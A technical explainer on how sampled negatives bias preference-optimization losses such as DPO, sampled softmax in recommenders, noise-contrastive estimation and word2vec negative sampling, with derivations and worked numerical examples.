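# Bias from sampled negatives in preference optimization, and how recommender systems corrected it

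## The normalising sum, the intended optimum and the errors sampling can cause

Preference optimization methods fine-tune a language model on judgments about which responses are better. Most commonly, each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a worse one, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Recommender systems learn in much the same way. When a user watches one video from a catalogue of millions, training raises that video's score relative to some videos the user did not watch. The preferred response or watched video is the *positive*, and each response or video it is compared with is a *negative*. Some procedure has to pick the negatives, because comparing the positive with everything else in the catalogue, let alone with every text a language model could write, would take too much computation.

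How that procedure picks negatives can change what the model learns. Researchers working on word embeddings (vectors that represent words) and on recommenders were the first to meet this problem and correct it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, later adopted very similar losses, sometimes with a correction, sometimes without one, and sometimes in a setting that needs none. Telling these cases apart takes a little mathematics, starting with the sum that sampling replaces.

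### A softmax over a catalogue

Take a catalogue of $n$ items. For a given user the model computes a score $o_i$ for each item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{o_j}.$$

$Z$ is the *normalising sum*, also called the partition function. If the user picked item $t$, the usual loss is $-\log p_t = -o_t + \log Z$. The term $-o_t$ involves one item, while $\log Z$ involves all of them, and the gradient inherits this. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampled Softmax with Random Fourier Features*, write it as

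$$\nabla L = -\nabla o_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \nabla o_i = -\nabla o_t + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}[\nabla o_s].$$

A training step raises the score of the picked item and lowers the score of every item in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. An item with probability 0.2 gets twice the downward push of an item with probability 0.1. The full loss therefore weights each negative by its current probability, and an approximation is good to the extent that it reproduces those weights.

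The computation needed to follow the rule exactly at each step grows linearly with $n$. The common shortcut is a *sampled softmax*, whose normalising sum runs over the positive and $m$ negatives sampled from a *proposal distribution*, $q$.

### The same sum in alignment

A language model also ends in a softmax, but this one runs over a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so hardware can compute it exactly for each token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole response. The standard objective in alignment, however, leads to a sum over all possible responses, which is too large to compute exactly. With that vocabulary, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

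That objective starts from a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good response $y$ is to prompt $x$, and a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen model from which preference training starts. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model viewed as a distribution over actions, here responses.) The aim is a policy with high average reward that stays close to the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

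The KL divergence is the average, under $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises it.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, derives line by line. Write $u(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference probability scaled up by the reward. Both terms then fit into a single average,

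$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log u(y)\big].$$

The average would be a KL divergence if $u$ were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because it does not sum to one over $y$. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

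The objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy $\pi$, and it is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the objective is maximised by $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalised. We call $\pi^*$ the *intended optimum*.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the same reading and describes training as approximating the posterior. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, still starts from the KL-regularised problem and the fact that it has exactly one optimal policy when $\beta > 0$.

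A toy case with four possible responses makes all of this easy to check by hand.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| Sum | 1 | | $Z = 1.6$ | 1 |

C has the highest reward, yet B is the most probable response under $\pi^*$, because the reference policy rarely produces C. A and D have equal rewards, so their probabilities keep the 5:1 ratio they have under the reference policy. A method that always favoured the highest-reward response, or that ignored the reference probabilities, would not produce $\pi^*$.

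### How DPO cancels the sum

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids computing it by using only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, in which $Z(x)$ cancels.

The method needs a model of how people choose between two responses. It uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents in terms of strengths: each item has a hidden strength $s_i > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i + s_j)$. Setting $s_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into

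$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the strengths are the numbers in the $e^{r/\beta}$ column. C beats A in 4 of 5 judgments, B beats A in 2 of 3, and A and D are equally likely to beat each other.

The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions about human judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number per response determines them, only the difference between two such numbers matters, and judgments of different pairs are independent and unaffected by the quirks of particular annotators. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. A proof that a loss reaches $\pi^*$ under Bradley-Terry may therefore not apply to real raters.

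The cancellation itself is short. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it drops out of their reward difference. Now replace $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ under training, and define its *implicit reward* as $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss, for a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

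$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the example, the implicit rewards at $\pi^*$ are $\log 2.5 = 0.916$ for C and $\log 0.625 = -0.470$ for A. Both are lower than the true rewards (1.386 and 0) by $\log Z = 0.470$, so their difference, 1.386, equals the true difference.

Rafailov and colleagues show that dropping $Z$ loses no information, because two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. A language model's response probabilities sum to one by construction, so once every gap between implicit rewards is right, their level is determined too and only one policy fits.

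Before every gap is right, though, a single pair constrains only its own gap. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

which pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Nothing in it holds the preferred response's probability up in absolute terms. Lambert points to a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap widened while the preferred response itself could become less probable. (Lambert dates the busiest period of work on DPO variants to 2024 and now treats DPO as one interchangeable optimizer within many rounds of post-training.)

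### Importance sampling

An older alternative to cancelling the sum is to estimate it from samples using importance sampling. This method estimates the average of a function $f$ under a target distribution $p$ when samples can only be drawn from a proposal $q$. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each sampled $f(y)$ by the *importance weight* $p(y)/q(y)$ and averages the results. As Owen (2025) sets out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, this estimate is unbiased because responses that $q$ draws too often get a smaller weight, which exactly offsets the oversampling.

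The catch is that the weight requires $p(y)$ itself, and so requires $Z$. When $Z$ is unknown, the usual remedy is to estimate it from the same draws. LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, derive the resulting *self-normalised* estimator this way. Compute weights $w_i$ up to an unknown constant, then divide by their total:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i f(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

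The unknown constant cancels, but the estimate is now a ratio of two random quantities. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so the estimator is biased for any finite number of draws, although the bias shrinks as the number of draws increases.

The running example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the target is $\pi^*$, the proposal is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and we want to estimate the probability of C under $\pi^*$, which is 0.25. Ordinary importance sampling gives C the weight $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$, so the estimate from a single draw is 2.5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The average is the correct 0.25, but an individual estimate can be 2.5 even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

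The self-normalised version uses the weights 1, 2, 4, 1. With a single draw the weight divides by itself and vanishes, so the estimate is 1 if the draw is C and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.1, which is the probability of C under the *proposal*. The correction has done nothing at all. With two draws there are three ways for C to appear: twice (probability 0.01, estimate 1), alongside A or D (probability 0.12, estimate 4/5), or alongside B (probability 0.06, estimate 4/6). That averages to 0.146. Continuing the calculation:

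| Draws | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: standard deviation | Self-normalised: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.53 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.24 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.247 |

A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. With one draw, the self-normalised estimate is biased, but its mean squared error is 0.1125, a fifth of the ordinary estimate's 0.5625. Part of the reason, which Llorente and Martino give in general form, is that a self-normalised estimate always lies between the smallest and largest values of $f$ among the draws.

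*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) quotes known bounds for functions with values between $-1$ and $1$. With $M$ draws, the bias is at most $12\kappa/M$ and the mean squared error at most $4\kappa/M$, where $\kappa$ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the example, $\kappa = 3.4/2.56 \approx 1.33$, so with ten draws the bound on the bias is 1.6, while the true bias is 0.028. The bound is too loose to be a useful estimate, but its form is right, because the bias does fall as $1/M$ and can be much larger when the proposal fits the target badly. If the proposal drew C once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, $\kappa$ would exceed 62. If it never drew C, no weight could correct for the omission, which is why Owen requires $q$ to be positive wherever the target is.

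### Three errors

Replacing the full sum with sampled negatives can cause three different errors, and the term "bias" is used for more than one of them.

The worst error is a wrong *minimiser*. The minimiser is the model at which the loss, averaged over unlimited data, is smallest. If that model isn't the intended one, even perfect optimisation produces the wrong model. Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word embeddings, has this problem if one expects probabilities from it, because its scores settle on a ratio that involves the sampling distribution.

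*Gradient bias* is the gap between the average sampled gradient and the gradient of the full loss. Sampled softmax has this bias even when the weights are correct. The standard version replaces $e^{o_j}$ for each sampled negative with $e^{o_j}/(m q_j)$. Practitioners do this by subtracting $\log(m q_j)$ from the score $o_j$, which is called the logQ correction. Rawat and colleagues point out that this makes the estimate of the normalising sum $Z$ unbiased. The gradient, however, contains $1/Z$, and inverting an unbiased estimate of $Z$ generally gives a biased estimate of $1/Z$.

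The same four responses illustrate this. If the scores make $e^{o}$ equal to 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D, the softmax equals $\pi^*$. Suppose B is the positive and we draw one negative uniformly from the other three. Each has probability 1/3, so its term is multiplied by 3. The estimated sum is 2.1, 1.8 or 0.9, depending on whether we draw A, C or D, and these average to the true $Z$ of 1.6. The estimated probability of B is $0.6$ divided by each sum, which gives 0.286, 0.333 or 0.667. These average to 0.429, above the true value of 0.375. The upward push on B should therefore be $1 - 0.375 = 0.625$, but it averages only 0.571.

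If we instead draw the negative from A, C and D in proportion to $e^o$, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, every weighted term equals 1, so the estimated sum is 1.6 on every draw and the error disappears. Blanc and Rendle (2017) prove in *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Kernel Based Sampling* that the sampled gradient is unbiased if and only if the negatives come from the model's own softmax distribution. Drawing from that distribution generally means computing the sum that sampling was supposed to avoid. For every other proposal, the bounds of Rawat and colleagues on the gradient bias shrink as $1/m$, and they get tighter as $q$ gets closer to being proportional to $e^{o}$.

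Does gradient bias change where training ends up? In this case it does, and the same example shows it. Put the model exactly at $\pi^*$ and let the positives arrive with frequencies $\pi^*$. The full softmax gradient is then zero, so training should stop. With one uniform negative per step, consider the average gradient on B's score:

- B is the positive with probability 0.375, which contributes $-0.375 \times 0.571 = -0.214$.
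- B serves as the negative for some other positive $i$, which contributes $\pi^*_i \pi^*_B / (\pi^*_i + 3\pi^*_B)$. Over A, C and D this adds up to $0.082 + 0.068 + 0.020 = 0.169$ (after rounding).

The total is $-0.045$, and the same calculation for D gives $+0.058$. Training therefore moves away from the correct answer, raising B, which is already the most probable response, and lowering D. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, states more generally that sampled softmax with a fixed number of negatives $m$ converges to a different solution from full softmax, however long it trains, so $m$ is in effect part of the definition of the loss.

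However, a biased gradient does not always change the minimiser. DPO on human-judged pairs uses a single negative, and its gradient is not that of any full softmax over responses, yet its minimiser is still $\pi^*$ under the Bradley-Terry model with enough coverage. When a loss has a biased gradient, its minimiser therefore needs to be checked separately.

*High variance* is the mildest of the three errors. The sampled gradients scatter widely around their average, but in no particular direction, so training only needs more steps or smaller ones. Blanc and Rendle separated variance from bias by training a small recurrent language model with a 10,000-word vocabulary, and YouTube recommenders over 10,000 and 100,000 videos, using several samplers and many values of $m$. Final quality depended on $m$ with uniform negatives, but not with negatives from the softmax distribution. Uniform sampling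 needed ten to a hundred times as many negatives as a sampler that roughly tracked the model's scores. All the samplers converged at about the same speed, and once $m$ was large enough to remove the bias, raising it further did not noticeably change that speed. Their explanation is that the random choice of training examples already contributes most of the noise.

Those experiments are from 2017 and the language model was tiny by present standards, so the multiples probably don't apply to current models. The qualitative finding still holds. *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index* (2025) attributes significant gradient bias to proposal distributions that stay fixed during training and don't depend on the input.

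### Who decided that the negative was worse?

Everything so far concerns how a loss handles its negatives. The remaining distinction is where the data came from, which can't be determined from the loss formula.

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference policy produces two responses to a prompt, and a person then says which is better, giving a *labelled comparison*. If the pair is A and C, C wins four times out of five and A wins once, and both outcomes enter the dataset.

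Recommenders usually have no explicit comparisons between items. They learn from clicks, purchases and viewings, and treat whatever the user did not choose as worse. These unchosen items are *assumed negatives*, since nobody compared them with the positive. Rendle notes that they include both items the user would dislike and items the system should recommend next. An assumed negative that is actually as good as the positive, or better, is a *false negative*.

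The same loss can be used with both kinds of data. Rendle shows that a sampled softmax with one negative is a logistic loss on the score difference, up to a correction term. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a similar result for alignment in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*. They start from a softmax over all responses and estimate its normalising sum, $Z$, from the preferred response and some sampled ones. With a single sample, the loss is DPO's. On this reading, a dispreferred response is a sample for estimating $Z$. The algebra is right, but it assumes that the preferred response came from $\pi^*$ and the other from a proposal distribution, and that no one judged between them.

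Suppose $\beta = 1$ and, in the pair A and C, C appears as the winner with frequency $a$ and A with frequency $b$. The loss on this pair is $-a \log \sigma(\Delta) - b \log \sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of C minus that of A. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $e^{\Delta} = a/b$.

With labelled comparisons, $a/b = 4$, because the raters prefer C four times as often as the other response. Sampling the pair more or less often scales $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

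With assumed negatives, C is the winner whenever the positive happens to be C and the sampled negative happens to be A. If positives come from $\pi^*$ and negatives from $q$, then

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\pi^*(C)\, q(A)}{\pi^*(A)\, q(C)}.$$

For $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ this is $(0.25 \times 0.5)/(0.3125 \times 0.1) = 4$, which is correct. For a uniform $q$ it is $0.25/0.3125 = 0.8$, so minimising the loss gives C a lower implicit reward than A, although C has the highest reward of the four responses. Both cases use the same loss function and the same positives.

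Much real preference data falls between the two kinds. Chen and colleagues describe a common method in which people or an AI model score several responses, and the dataset then pairs the preferred response with the lowest-scoring one. The negative has been rated, so it isn't merely assumed to be worse. But if the scores have no noise, C beats A in every comparison, the ratio $a/b$ is infinite, and the loss doesn't include the 4:1 split that encodes the size of the reward difference.

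## Word2vec: why negative sampling learns a ratio instead of a probability

Word2vec learns word embeddings by predicting the words near a given word in a text. The exact loss needs a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which has between $10^5$ and $10^7$ terms according to *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013). The paper replaces this loss with negative sampling, a simplified version of an older method called noise-contrastive estimation. The simplification removes the one term that kept the sampling distribution from affecting the result.

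### Telling real words from noise words

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed fitting a model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models* (Mnih and Teh, 2012) applied the idea to predicting words. Let $c$ be a context, such as the preceding words, and let $s(w,c)$ be the model's score for word $w$ in that context. For each real word, which comes from the true distribution $p(w \mid c)$, the method draws $k$ noise words from a proposal $q(w)$. A common choice for $q$ is the *unigram distribution*, which gives each word a probability equal to its share of the corpus.

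Now pick a word from the mixed pile and ask whether it is real. Noise words are $k$ times as numerous, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{real} \mid w,c) = \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid c) + k\,q(w)} = \sigma\big(\log p(w \mid c) - \log(k\,q(w))\big).$$

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) puts the model's score where $\log p(w \mid c)$ stands. Following the notation of Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, in *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation*, write $\Delta(w) = s(w,c) - \log(k\,q(w))$. The loss for one context is then

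$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}[\log \sigma(\Delta(w))] - k\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\log \sigma(-\Delta(w))],$$

and it contains no sum over the vocabulary once samples stand in for the two averages.

To find the minimiser, collect every term that involves one particular word. That word contributes $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - kq \log \sigma(-\Delta)$, whose derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-p\,\sigma(-\Delta) + kq\,\sigma(\Delta)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, the derivative is zero when

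$$e^{\Delta} = \frac{p(w \mid c)}{k\,q(w)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(w,c) = \log p(w \mid c).$$

Both $q$ and $k$ cancel. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, prove that this is the only extremum, provided the noise has non-zero probability wherever the data do. They also stress that the exponentiated scores are not constrained to sum to one, though at the optimum they do.

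NCE is therefore another case of a biased gradient with a correct minimiser. Mnih and Teh write its gradient (for the objective being maximised) as

$$\sum_{w} \frac{k\,q(w)}{p_\theta(w \mid c) + k\,q(w)}\,\big(p(w \mid c) - p_\theta(w \mid c)\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w \mid c),$$

where $p_\theta = e^{s}$. Without the leading fraction this would be the gradient of the full softmax loss. The fraction is always between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so for any finite $k$ the two gradients differ, although both vanish at $p_\theta = p$. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, list NCE as consistent only asymptotically, as the number of negatives increases. They are asking when NCE reproduces the full softmax loss and its gradient, whereas the proof by Gutmann and Hyvärinen concerns where the loss ends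 up with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it.

### What few noise samples cost in practice

With limited data, the noise distribution $q$ and the number of noise samples per data point $k$ affect the estimator's accuracy. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that if the noise distribution equals the data distribution and the model is already normalised, the estimator's variance for large datasets is $1 + 1/k$ times that of maximum likelihood. One noise sample per data point therefore doubles the variance, while ten increase it by 10%. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, because a model can distinguish data from very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

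Mnih and Teh measured the effect on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 930,000 training words with a 10,000-word vocabulary. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. (A perplexity of 160 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 160 words, so lower is better.)

| Source of the noise words | 1 per real word | 5 per real word | 25 per real word | 100 per real word |
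|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram distribution | 192.5 | 172.6 | 163.1 | 159.1 |
| Uniform distribution | 291.0 | 233.7 | 195.1 | 173.2 |

Exact maximum likelihood reached a perplexity of 163.5 in 21 hours, and every unigram NCE run took about 1.5 hours. The perplexities differ widely even though the minimiser should not depend on $q$ or $k$. Variance is probably one reason. The other is that this small model, with 100-dimensional vectors and two words of context, could not represent the true distribution exactly. The weights in the gradient therefore determine which errors remain, and those weights do depend on $q$ and $k$. Mnih and Teh also tried importance sampling, which diverged in almost every run once the model had moved away from the unigram distribution and a few importance weights became very large.

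In a binary test, the score must equal $\log p(w \mid c)$ itself, so each context needs its own correct normalising constant. Mnih and Teh first learned one constant per context and stored them in a table, then found that fixing them all at 1 worked equally well. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that a ranking version of NCE is consistent under weaker assumptions than the binary version. This is probably because ranking the real word against noise words in the same context uses only score differences, so any constant for that context cancels.

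### What word2vec leaves out

Mikolov and colleagues kept the binary test and dropped the subtraction. For a real word $w$ and noise words $w_1, \dots, w_k$, their *negative sampling* loss is

$$L_{\text{NEG}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(w,c)\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(-s(w_i,c)\big),$$

where the score is the dot product of two learned vectors, one for the word and one for the context. In word2vec's skip-gram model, to which they applied this loss, the context is a single nearby word. They were open about the change. NCE needs the numerical value of $q(w)$ for each sample and negative sampling needs only the samples. NCE approximately maximises the softmax likelihood, but they wanted good vectors and had no use for probabilities. They recommend 5 to 20 negatives for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones.

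Word2vec's negatives are assumed negatives, as defined in the previous section. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) explains why the loss needs them. With only positive pairs, training could make all the vectors identical and long, with dot products of about 40, which would give every real pair a probability of almost 1. Random pairs rule out that solution. The program labels them negative without checking whether they occur in the text, so a word like "the" appears as both a positive and a negative for almost every context. Its score settles where the upward push from the positives balances the downward push from the negatives.

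In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where that balance lies. Suppose the corpus yields $N(c)$ training pairs with context $c$, and $N(w,c)$ of them contain the word $w$. (Levy and Goldberg sample contexts for a word instead of words for a context, but the result is symmetric in the two.)

1. The pair $(w,c)$ appears as a positive $N(w,c)$ times.
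2. Each of the $N(c)$ positives brings $k$ negatives, so $w$ appears as a negative for $c$ about $k\,N(c)\,q(w)$ times.
3. With $x = s(w,c)$, the pair's total contribution to the loss is $-N(w,c)\log\sigma(x) - k\,N(c)\,q(w)\log\sigma(-x)$.
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives $N(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) = k\,N(c)\,q(w)\,\sigma(x)$, and therefore $e^{x} = N(w,c)/\big(k\,N(c)\,q(w)\big)$.
5. Since $N(w,c)/N(c)$ is the conditional frequency $p(w \mid c)$,

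$$s(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w)} - \log k.$$

If $q$ is the unigram distribution $p(w)$, the first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the word and the context:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w)}.$$

PMI is positive when the word is more common in this context than elsewhere, zero when it is as common, and negative when it is less common. Word2vec's scores converge to PMI minus $\log k$, which is the log of a probability ratio, shifted by a constant.

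Comparing this with NCE shows what the missing term did. The best possible classifier has log-odds of $\log p(w \mid c) - \log(k\,q(w))$ under either loss. NCE supplies the second part from outside, so the score only has to account for the first. In word2vec the score is all there is, and it absorbs both parts. (Levy and Goldberg give NCE's own target as $\log p(w \mid c) - \log k$. That extra constant disappears when the loss subtracts the full $\log(k\,q(w))$, as Mnih and Kavukcuoglu's does.)

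The derivation assumes that each pair's score can vary independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. With shorter vectors, the scores are a compromise that fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, because frequent pairs contribute more terms to the loss.

### The 0.75 exponent and a worked example

Word2vec does not actually use plain unigram noise. Mikolov and colleagues raised each word's frequency to the power 0.75 and renormalised, because this worked significantly better than either unigram or uniform noise on every task they tried. Putting $q(w) = p(w)^{0.75}/S$ into the formula, where $S$ is the sum of $p(v)^{0.75}$ over the vocabulary, gives

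$$s(w,c) = \log p(w \mid c) - 0.75 \log p(w) + \log S - \log k.$$

The last two terms are the same for every word, so the exponent sets how much the score penalises a word for being common. The penalty is full at 1, partial at 0.75 and zero at 0, where the noise is uniform.

Suppose $k = 5$ and two words each have probability 0.02 in some context, but one is common, with an overall frequency of 0.01, and the other is rare, with a frequency of 0.0001. If the context occurs 10,000 times, each word appears there 200 times as a positive. The program also draws 50,000 negatives for that context. With unigram noise, about 500 of them are the common word and about 5 are the rare word, so the ratio of positive to negative appearances is 0.4 for the common word and 40 for the rare one.

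| Training method | Common word's score | Rare word's score | Gap | Rare word's advantage after a softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE, any noise | −3.91 | −3.91 | 0 | none |
| Negative sampling, unigram noise | −0.92 | 3.69 | 4.61 | 100 times |
| Negative sampling, 0.75 exponent | −2.07 + log S | 1.39 + log S | 3.45 | 32 times |
| Negative sampling, uniform noise over 100,000 words | 5.99 | 5.99 | 0 | none |

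The two words are equally likely in this context, but sampling from a softmax over word2vec's scores would produce the rare one 32 times as often as the common one, or 100 times as often with unigram noise. More training doesn't help, because these scores minimize the loss. Raising $k$ doesn't help either, because neither of its two effects changes the gap between the words' scores. According to Levy, Goldberg and Dagan's *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, more negatives give a better estimate of the noise distribution and lower every score by $\log k$.

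### Why embeddings came to no harm

People who use word2vec rarely look at the scores. They compare the word vectors, usually by cosine similarity, to find words with similar meanings. A word's overall frequency mostly interferes with this comparison. "The" has a high probability next to nearly every noun, so seeing it beside a noun reveals little about the noun's meaning. Dividing by overall frequency removes this effect, which is why linguists were using PMI to measure word association long before word2vec.

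Dropping the correction did not reduce accuracy in a comparison by Mikolov and colleagues. On a set of analogy questions ("Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?"), they got 59% right with negative sampling and 53% with NCE, using five noise words and 38 minutes of training for each. This is one comparison on one dataset, and it doesn't show that the changed target caused the improvement.

Levy and Goldberg tested their formula on English Wikipedia, with 1.5 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. They first compared word2vec's loss with the optimum the formula predicts. With one negative per positive, the loss was 31.4% away from that optimum for 100-dimensional vectors and 7.4% away for 1,000-dimensional vectors. The formula is therefore fairly accurate for long vectors but only a rough description of short ones.

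They then computed PMI minus $\log k$ directly from counts, without neural training, set all negative values to zero so that the table would fit in memory, and used its rows as word vectors. These vectors came within 0.0001% of the optimal loss. The vectors also did slightly better than word2vec's on two tests against human similarity ratings (correlations of 0.687 against 0.666 and 0.721 against 0.716, with the best $k$ for each) and on a mixed set of analogies (65.5% against 61.9%). But word2vec did much better on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest" (62.7% against 46.6%), so a near-optimal loss doesn't guarantee the best vectors. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec does better on the grammatical analogies because it gives frequent pairs more weight.

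The later study with Dagan explains why the 0.75 exponent helps. PMI overrates rare words because a word's overall frequency is in the denominator, so a word that occurs only a handful of times gets a huge PMI with any context it appears in. The exponent makes rare words more common among the negatives, which reduces their scores. When Levy and colleagues built the same smoothing into PMI tables computed from counts, performance rose by more than 3 points per task on average. None of this proves that PMI-like scores must yield good word vectors. Goldberg and Levy had written earlier in 2014 that "We don't really know" why the method works, and the later paper reports no formal proof either.

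### Why a model that outputs probabilities needs the missing term

*Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (Dyer, 2014) shows that the two methods differ in their classifier. NCE uses $e^{s}/(e^{s} + k\,q(w))$, while negative sampling uses $e^{s}/(e^{s} + 1)$. The two are equal only if $k\,q(w) = 1$ for every word, which requires uniform noise and as many negatives as there are words in the vocabulary. Dyer concludes that in every other case negative sampling does not optimise the likelihood of the language model, and he recommends NCE for anyone who wants a language model.

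His exception is slightly narrower than necessary if we normalise the scores afterwards. With uniform noise and any $k$, the learned score is $\log p(w \mid c)$ plus a constant, which a softmax removes, as the last row of the table shows. Uniform noise still seems a poor choice for other reasons, judging by Mnih and Teh's perplexities.

There is also a way to repair the scores from unigram noise. The distortion has a known form, so one can undo it after training. Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger (2017), in *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations*, trained recurrent language models with word2vec's loss and then, at test time, multiplied each $e^{s}$ by the word's overall frequency before normalising:

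$$\hat p(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{s(w,c)}\,p(w)}{\sum_{v} e^{s(v,c)}\,p(v)}.$$

In the worked example this gives $0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.004$ for the common word and $40 \times 0.0001 = 0.004$ for the rare one, so they are equally likely again. The repaired models reached a perplexity of 98.4 on the Penn Treebank, against 104.3 for NCE, and 65.8 against 69.3 on a dataset of 0.8 billion words. Larger models of the time did much better than either, so these results are useful only as confirmation that the correction works. Melamud and colleagues thus qualify Dyer's conclusion. The raw scores are not log probabilities, but anyone who knows $q$ can convert them.

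The conversion has to match the noise used in training. *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (2016) notes that a model trained with a smoothing exponent needs the same exponent at test time. Multiplying by plain frequency after training with an exponent of 0.75 would overcorrect. In the example, it would make the common word $100^{0.25} \approx 3.2$ times as likely as the rare one.

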